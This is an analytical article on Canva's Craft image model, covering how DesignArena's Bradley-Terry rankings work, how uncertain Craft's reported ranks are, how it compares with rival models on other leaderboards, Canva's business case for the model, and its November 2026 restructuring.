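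### How DesignArena turns votes into a ranking

The start-up Arcada Labs runs DesignArena. The company's profile at Y Combinator, an American start-up investor, calls the site the first crowdsourced benchmark for AI-generated design.

According to Huge Magazine (2026), a visitor types a prompt and four models respond at the same time. The site shows the results two at a time without naming the models, and the visitor picks the better one in each pair. One session produces five comparisons, so a single visitor can compare nearly all of the six possible pairs.

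DesignArena then fits a Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method for turning wins and losses into a ranking. Each image model has a strength s, and the chance that model A beats model B is:

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

According to DesignArena's changelog, every model starts with a strength of 1.0. Software adjusts all the strengths in up to 200 rounds and stops early once they have settled to within 0.0001. In the usual version of this method, a model's new strength in each round is its number of wins divided by a sum over its opponents:

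new s_A = wins of A / Σ [n_AB / (s_A + s_B)]

Here n_AB is the number of times A met opponent B. Suppose there are only two models and A wins 53 of 100 votes. A's new strength is 53 / (100 / 2) = 1.06 and B's is 47 / (100 / 2) = 0.94. The first formula then gives A a 53% chance of winning, which matches the votes, so a second round doesn't change the strengths. With dozens of models the process takes more rounds, because beating a strong opponent has to count for more than beating a weak one.

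DesignArena adopted the Bradley-Terry model on 7 October 2025 after finding an unspecified "oversight" in its earlier Elo system. Elo ratings come from chess and usually change after every game, so the order of the games affects the result. A Bradley-Terry model uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter.

Leaderboards usually convert strengths into Elo-style ratings, which are easier to read. DesignArena uses a rating scale of 400, as chess does, and the standard Elo formula with that scale is:

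P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

If model A's rating is 20 points higher than model B's, A's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.05)), or about 53%. Most people would struggle to notice such a small difference in quality. A gap of 100 points gives the higher-rated model a 64% chance, and a gap of 200 gives it 76%.

### Craft's debut

송 reports five ranks for Craft, all of them supplied by Canva:

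| Category | Craft's rank | Models ranked |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 4th | Not stated |
| People and portraits | 1st | 87 |
| Landscapes and nature | 1st | 85 |
| Abstract images and patterns | 2nd | Not stated |
| Products | 4th | Not stated |

The three models ahead of Craft overall were GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, GPT-Image-2.5-Flare and GPT-Image-2, according to Europa Press' *Canva introduce su propio modelo de generación de imágenes* (2026). All three come from OpenAI.

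Canva also said that Canva Research had become the second-ranked image generation laboratory in the world. This follows from Craft's fourth place if laboratories are ranked by their best model, because OpenAI holds the top three places. The claim about laboratories therefore adds no evidence for the claim about Craft. A ranking by the average of each laboratory's models could be quite different, especially if it included the older models from Leonardo.Ai.

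The number of models in a category also matters little, because long leaderboards contain many old models that no longer compete for the top places. Coming first of 87 is hardly more impressive than beating the ten strongest.

Canva's figures come from votes by DesignArena's visitors, so they are more independent than a test run by Canva. But Canva chose which ranks to announce, and a company that picks from many categories will naturally pick its best results. 송 repeats a caution from the magazine *Open* that readers should treat the ranks as the company's claims, not as a universal measure of ability.

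### How certain fourth place is

Neither 송 nor Europa Press gives Craft's rating, so its distance from third or fifth place is unclear. It is also unclear how many votes Craft had received when Canva announced the result. DesignArena flags new models until they have at least 50 comparisons, which is a low threshold. For a model that wins about half its votes, the 95% margin of error on the share of wins after n votes is roughly:

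± 0.98 / √n

With 50 votes, the margin of error is 14 percentage points, or about 100 rating points, in either direction, which is enough to move a model many places. To be confident that a 20-point rating lead over one rival is real, a site needs about 1,200 votes between the two models.

Ranks within a category are less certain because they are based on fewer votes. If Craft had 2,000 comparisons in total and a tenth of them were portraits, the margin of error for portraits would be about 48 rating points. Craft could rank first by luck if several models had similar ratings. Luck is less likely to explain first place in two categories and second in another, so Craft is probably strong at pictures of this kind.

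### The missing ranks for text

In Canva's figures, Craft ranks first in two of the four categories, pictures of people and pictures of scenery, although Canva markets it as a model for design. None of the four categories centres on lettering or layout, though a product picture may include a label.

The portrait result is still useful to Canva, since many designs contain a photograph of a person. But it is poor evidence that a planning stage helps, because a single face in the centre of a picture needs very little planning.

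Craft is likely to be somewhat weaker in the categories that Canva did not mention, because a model that performed as well everywhere as Craft did in these four would probably rank higher than fourth overall. Text may or may not be one of the weaker categories. The overall rank is only weak evidence, because it depends on how many votes each category contributes.

DesignArena has separate leaderboards for images, logos, graphic design and image editing. According to Aigazine, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image led the image and logo boards earlier in 2026, while OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 led graphic design and another OpenAI model led editing. Craft has no confirmed rank on the logo, graphic design or editing boards, which are the closest to Canva's business.

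Other companies do publish results for text rendering. Microsoft released MAI-Image-2.6 in August 2026, and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports that the model's rating for text rendering rose 91 points over the previous version, compared with 79 points overall. A similar figure for Craft would be far more useful to a customer who makes posters than its rank for landscapes.

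Even a high rank for text would leave some doubt about Craft's accuracy, because voters judge quickly. A visitor choosing between two concert posters may prefer the one with better colours and miss that it gives the wrong date. Sacra contrasts DesignArena's focus on immediate popularity with measures of professional quality, readiness for production and suitability for a brand. Counting errors would test these qualities more directly, but no confirmed outside test compares the number of spelling and layout mistakes made by Craft and its rivals.

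### Canva's internal test

Canva also ran its own evaluation, in which designers and researchers judged more than 25,000 pairs of images, each with one image from Craft and one from a leading model. Professional designers are better able than casual visitors to notice uneven spacing or a headline that is hard to read. 송 reports the number of pairs but not how often Craft won, and there are no confirmed win rates against any rival, so we can't tell whether Craft did better than the other models.

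A test this large does keep sampling error small. If Canva divided the pairs equally among five rivals, each rival would have 5,000, and the margin of error on each win rate would be about 1.4 percentage points. The real margin is probably wider, because judgements of the same prompt tend to agree. When judges see m pairs for each prompt, the number of independent judgements is effectively:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

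Here ρ measures how closely judgements of the same prompt agree, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (complete agreement). With 100 prompts, 50 pairs for each and ρ = 0.1, the 5,000 judgements give only as much precision as about 850 independent ones. The margin of error grows to 3.4 points, still small enough to detect a clear lead.

More judgements can't correct a biased choice of prompts. Suppose Craft wins 60% of comparisons on portraits and 40% on menus. If portraits make up 80% of the test and menus 20%, Craft wins 56% overall, but with the proportions reversed it wins 44%. Each result would be accurate for its own mix of prompts. The best mix for Canva would match what its users request, but it is unclear how Canva chose its prompts.

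The judges can also introduce bias. Researchers who have spent months looking at Craft's output may recognise its style even in unlabelled images, and they have an interest in its success. Canva also used designers' feedback to train Craft. If the same designers then judged it, the test would partly measure how well Craft had learned their tastes, which would exaggerate its lead among designers in general.

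Canva may have better evidence than either kind of vote. Sacra points out that companies such as Canva and Adobe can see which outputs people publish, edit, export or discard. If Dream Lab users exported a larger share of Craft's images than of Phoenix's, that would suggest Craft is more useful for real work. Comparing Craft with OpenAI's or Google's models would be harder, because Canva would have to offer them to similar users for similar tasks.

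### The rivals on other leaderboards

Two other public leaderboards help to show how strong Craft's competitors are. Arena (2026) ranked 87 image models on 21 November from 2.2 million votes. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* also uses blind votes, and the version used here predates Craft, with its newest models dating from September 2026. Their ratings for some of the main competitors are:

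| Model | Developer | Arena | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | OpenAI | 1,420 (1st) | 1,195 (1st) |
| GPT-Image-2 | OpenAI | 1,386 (3rd) | 1,171 (3rd) |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | OpenAI | 1,383 (4th) | 1,189 (2nd) |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | Microsoft | 1,334 (7th) | 1,148 (5th) |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | SpaceXAI | 1,326 (8th) | 1,153 (4th) |
| Nano Banana 2 | Google | 1,266 (13th) | 1,124 (6th) |
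| Muse Image | Meta | 1,256 (15th) | 1,112 (7th) |

Ratings from different sites are not comparable, because each site chooses its own starting point. Artificial Analysis, for example, fixes an open model called FLUX.2 [dev] at 1,000. The two sites also test some models at different quality settings. Rating differences between models on the same site are more informative.

OpenAI ranks highly on all three leaderboards. The three models that beat Craft on DesignArena are in the top four on Arena and are the top three on Artificial Analysis. The top two there are only six points apart, though, and each has a nine-point margin of error, so their order could easily be wrong.

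Google's Nano Banana 2.1 was ninth on Arena, while the older Nano Banana Pro had fallen to 21st within a year of its release. Nano Banana Pro still has an advantage over Craft for print because of its 4K resolution.

Meta's Muse Image costs about a cent an image on Arena's list, a quarter of the price of GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, and no model at the same price or below has a higher rating. Price matters for a company with as many free users as Canva, but rankings based only on votes don't account for it. Seedream 5.5, from TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance, is also cheap at about two cents an image, and it ranked ninth in the art category that Arena published on 29 November.

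The sites disagree most about the size of the gaps between models. Sunburst leads Muse Image by 164 points on Arena, which implies that it wins 72% of the time, but by 83 points on Artificial Analysis, which implies 62%. The margins of error on Artificial Analysis are about ten points, so chance can't explain the difference. It probably comes from different prompts, voters, quality settings and methods of calculation, which could also make Craft's place on DesignArena hard to reproduce elsewhere.

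The type of prompt alone can change a model's position. For its category rankings, Arena counts only votes on prompts about that subject and otherwise uses the same method. Nano Banana 2.1 was ninth on the main list with 1,318 points, but 13th in the art category eight days later with 1,274. New votes and models may explain some of the difference, but a model with many votes would not usually drop 44 points in a week.

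Craft was not in the top 15 on Arena on either date in November. It may have ranked lower, but given how well it did on DesignArena, it seems more likely that Arena had not added it yet. In that case, no second leaderboard has confirmed Canva's result.

Which company comes second also depends on the site. When companies are ranked by their best model, Canva Research is second on DesignArena and Microsoft is second on Arena, where its MAI-Image-2.7 was fifth behind four OpenAI models. SpaceXAI is second on Artificial Analysis, but its lead over Microsoft is too small to be certain.

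The older models from Leonardo.Ai were much weaker. Lucid Origin was 80th of 87 on Arena. On Artificial Analysis, its stronger version was 94th of 165 with 913 points, and the best version of Phoenix was 128th with 842. By the standard formula for converting scores to win rates, Lucid Origin would beat GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst about one time in six. If Craft performs as well elsewhere as it did on DesignArena, Canva went from far behind the leading models to just below them in the 14 months after Lucid Origin's release.

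### Craft's rank since the launch

Craft's rank on DesignArena in early December 2026 is unconfirmed. Its debut position may already be out of date, because newer models can quickly push a model down the rankings even if voters like it as much as before. Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 entered Arena in second place on 10 August and was seventh by 21 November. The five models that had overtaken it were all newer, four from OpenAI and one from Microsoft.

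Three of those five (GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst, GPT-Image-2.6 Flare and MAI-Image-2.7) were not among the models ahead of Craft in October. If DesignArena has since added all three and they rank above Craft, then Craft will have dropped from fourth to seventh, and Microsoft will have overtaken Canva in the ranking of laboratories.

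## Reception and the weeks after the launch

Several early articles about Craft discuss Canva's announcement rather than images the writers made themselves. *Canva Craft* (Torres, 2026), an article on the website Explosion, draws on reports by The Verge and TechCrunch. Torres likens the two-stage design to a contractor sketching a floor plan before laying bricks and calls Canva's promise of lower costs crucial, but notes that the reports include no speed comparisons or prices that would let readers check that promise.

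gen-ai.news was more enthusiastic about a specialised model. The site argued that Canva's customers need posters, presentations and marketing material more than photographic portraits, and that a model trained on designs should produce images that need less correction. That is reasonable, but the site also expected Craft to favour graphic design over photorealism, and Craft's best published ranks are for portraits and landscapes. The training data was a poor guide to the model's strengths, at least in the categories Canva chose to announce.

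A month before the launch, Cameron Adams made the related argument that brands should look beyond the biggest AI models, as reported in *Why Canva hit the brakes on its new AI features* (John, 2026). Adams was not a neutral judge, since Canva, a smaller company, was about to release its own alternative.

There are no confirmed comments on Craft from named AI researchers outside Canva or from designers who have used it for paid work. The visitors who vote on DesignArena are the largest outside group known to have judged Craft by its images. They vote blind, so Canva's publicity can't sway them, but they don't have to finish a design or send it to a client. Canva users' opinions of Craft are also unclear. Canva added an "off" switch for generative AI in November, which suggests that some users dislike such features in general but is weak evidence of what they think of Craft.

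Business writers were more interested in why Canva needed the model. According to 송, the Australian news site Startup Daily saw Craft as both a product and a defence. It asked whether people who can make ads or social media posts with the chatbot they already use will also pay for a design subscription.

### Keeping users at a bearable cost

Canva says Craft gives it more control over quality, speed and cost. Users now expect to generate pictures inside a design tool, so Canva has to offer the feature even if it brings in no direct revenue. If the pictures are poor, people will make them in ChatGPT and may not come back. Canva can rent a good model, but then its most active users can cost it more than they pay. A strong in-house model could solve both problems.

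A paid user brings in about $118 a year, or roughly $10 a month. One who makes 100 images a month would cost Canva $3 a month if it rented a model at 3 cents an image, but only 30 cents if it could make each image itself for 0.3 cents. Canva also wouldn't have to retain many subscribers to cover Craft's fixed costs. If research and training cost $100 million a year, Canva would recover that by keeping roughly 850,000 paid users who would otherwise have left, or 2.7% of the total. These costs are illustrative, and the second calculation leaves out the expense of running the model.

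It also credits Craft with every subscriber who stays for the image generator. Canva could keep many of those subscribers by renting one of the OpenAI models that rank above Craft. Canva therefore gains only the saving on each image from owning a model, plus the subscriptions of any users who prefer Craft's pictures. Startup Daily points out that a company with its own model still spends heavily on development and computing power. A cheap image model also doesn't reduce the cost of the language-model calls Canva's agent uses to plan a campaign.

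The argument is most convincing for free users, who want huge numbers of decent images and bring in no subscription income to pay an outside supplier. Even for them, it depends on what each Craft image costs Canva, and there is no confirmed figure.

### Whether a chatbot is enough

A sceptic might doubt that Craft helps Canva, even if the model is good. Someone who needs a flyer for a garage sale and already has ChatGPT open can make one there without a second subscription. That flyer will probably look at least as good, because OpenAI's models were ahead of Craft on DesignArena when Craft debuted. On this view, Craft also speeds up a change that threatens Canva, since better image models leave users with fewer mistakes to correct in an editor.

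Canva's plan to connect Craft to AI assistants may give people even less reason to pay for the editor, because they could get Craft's pictures through a chatbot. Canva could still gain if the chatbot sends people to the editor to change their pictures.

Hinchliffe (2026), in *Canva's AI reckoning is forcing Melanie Perkins to rethink the company*, writes that Canva has been hurt by competition from other AI tools and by the cost of the AI features that users now demand. The evidence that users have left is thin, since it comes mainly from the unnamed person who told The Information that more of them had turned to ChatGPT. Canva was still very popular in March, when the venture capital firm a16z ranked it third among AI products on the web and fourth among AI mobile apps by use (Fortune, 2026). However, the ranking predates both OpenAI's April image model and Craft, and if it counts every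 visit to Canva, it doesn't show how many people came for AI.

Canva's best reply is that subscribers pay for what they can do after generating the first picture. A café chain that changes its prices every month, for example, needs menus its staff can edit, with the same fonts and colours as its posters and loyalty cards. Several people may have to work on the file before a manager approves it. A flat image from a chatbot helps little with any of this, so Craft only has to be good enough that customers don't leave Canva to get a picture.

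Editable designs are more useful to a café chain than to someone advertising a garage sale. About seven-eighths of Canva's recurring revenue at the end of 2025 came from individuals and teams with 25 or fewer seats. Many of these customers are small businesses that regularly need editable designs, but others make only a few flyers a year and have the least reason to keep paying. Canva's advantage also may not last, because chatbot makers can add editable layers to their own products.

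In July, Adams described Canva as an AI company that happens to do design, according to The News International's *We're now an AI company, not a design one, says Canva cofounder* (2026). That description fits Canva's spending and ambitions, but it understates the importance of its design product. Canva's best defence against OpenAI's stronger image models is its templates, its editor and the files that its customers' teams already share.

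For 송, the main question is whether AI use helps Canva keep subscribers. Comparing renewal rates between subscribers who use Craft and those who don't would not settle this, because enthusiastic users are more likely both to try new features and to renew. Canva could instead give a random group of subscribers a higher Craft limit and see whether more of them renew. There are no confirmed results from such a test.

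### The November restructuring

On 4 November 2026, thirteen days after Craft's release, Melanie Perkins told staff that a restructuring would affect 1,271 people, 22% of Canva's workforce. Stan (2026) explains in *'The hardest moment in our thirteen-year history'* that some will lose their jobs, some will change roles and others will be asked to relocate, so the total is not a count of layoffs. Canva would not confirm how many people it expected to lay off, according to Information Age's *Canva cuts jobs in major restructure affecting 1,200 staff* (2026).

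This is Canva's first company-wide round of job cuts. Stan and others call it the company's first round overall, but there were smaller ones before it. Information Age notes that most of Canva's technical writers lost their jobs in 2025, and that the company reportedly cut over 30 finance positions earlier in 2026.

Perkins wrote that Canva needed to "refound" itself around small teams free to make decisions. Canva is merging its product, growth and platform teams into one organisation, removing layers of management and replacing narrow specialist jobs with broader ones. Sydney will become the main base for more of the product teams. Most hybrid workers will have to come to an office two or three days a week from January 2027.

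Everyone who leaves will receive at least six months' salary, including any payments the law requires. Greenwood (2026), in *Canva exit package praised as tech company announces layoffs*, lists other benefits, including career coaching and a year of healthcare cover. Human Resources Director's *Canva job cuts affect 1,271 roles in first redundancy round* (2026) adds that the healthcare applies only where Canva already provides it. People who leave before their first anniversary will keep the shares they have earned, which they would normally forfeit. Former staff can also apply for US$10,000 grants to start a business or a community project, and Canva will take no stake in the results.

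Jasveer Singh, chief executive of the dating company KnotDating, called the terms a "master-class", and Hinchliffe reports that people on LinkedIn praised the package and the candour of Perkins's note. Hinchliffe, who profiled Perkins in 2022, agrees and says more companies should be as honest when things go wrong. The note is less candid about the number of layoffs, which is probably what staff most wanted to know.

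### The causes Perkins gave

Perkins said Canva's growth had slowed for the first time in a decade, and she called 2026 its "hardest year yet". She also wrote that "new technology" was changing what people can create, how they create it and what they expect from products. Her third reason was that Canva has staff in 37 countries, which she said had brought talent but made it harder to gather the right people to solve complex problems. The company had tried "many ways" in recent years to bring its product, growth and platform teams closer together.

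According to Information Age, the note does not refer directly to generative AI, so it presumably does not mention Craft either. None of the reasons Perkins gave involves Craft or Canva Research, and it is unclear whether the research group lost staff.

The timing of the layoffs is not evidence that Craft's launch led to them. Perkins said she decided on them after months of thinking about how to prepare Canva for its next stage, so planning almost certainly began before the release. The slower growth she cited was also public by August, when Canva cut its revenue forecast.

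Outside explanations of the cuts give AI a larger role. Information Age points to free tools that let people complete projects that once required dedicated software, and says AI is also changing the skills Canva wants from its staff. Slashdot's *Canva To Cut Or Relocate 22% of Global Workforce* (2026) quotes a report by The Guardian that connects the cuts to a wider struggle between software companies and cheaper AI rivals. Other large Australian software companies also cut jobs in 2026. Human Resources Director lists 1,600 cuts at Atlassian, which makes software for workplace teams, and 2,000 at WiseTech Global, which makes software for freight companies.

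These accounts are compatible with the note, since "new technology" almost certainly means AI here. But they can't show how much lost customers, high AI costs and a wish to run the company with fewer people each contributed to the restructuring. A cheaper image model like Craft could help with costs and perhaps with customers, but it wouldn't reduce layers of management.

An episode from earlier in 2026 suggests that the founders were already thinking about the size of the workforce. Cliff Obrecht wrote an internal message pointing out that Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had made 73 releases in 52 days. He attached a picture that listed its headcount as 2,300 to 2,500, about half of Canva's. Staff objected, and the message disappeared within hours. Capital Brief reports that Perkins then reassured employees and that a spokesperson said there were no plans for layoffs. That statement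 may have been true at the time, but Obrecht's comparison resembles Perkins's November argument for small, fast teams.

### Leonardo.Ai and the plans for a listing

Before Craft came out, Canva had also denied planning job cuts at Leonardo.Ai. The Australian reported that Canva had "quietly benched" its AI video unit there, and that staff expected many or most of their colleagues to lose their jobs. Canva responded that it was speeding up a planned integration and not retreating, according to Capital Brief's *Canva rules out job cuts as part of Leonardo AI integration*.

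Both descriptions could be partly right, because merging a start-up into its parent can end projects and remove duplicate jobs without ending the research. Craft shows that researchers from Leonardo.Ai continued to work on image generation. It is unclear whether Canva still has a separate video group, or how many of the 1,271 people affected in November came from Leonardo.Ai.

Canva has no confirmed date for its stock market listing, and Shilovsky wrote in August that it could delay the listing further because of pressure on its valuation. The restructuring may eventually help by lowering costs, but everyone who leaves gets at least six months' pay, so Canva will save little on those salaries before about May 2027. Investors who examine its accounts before then will see the cost of the exit packages but little of the savings.

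There are also no confirmed figures for the number of people who use Craft or the number of images they make.
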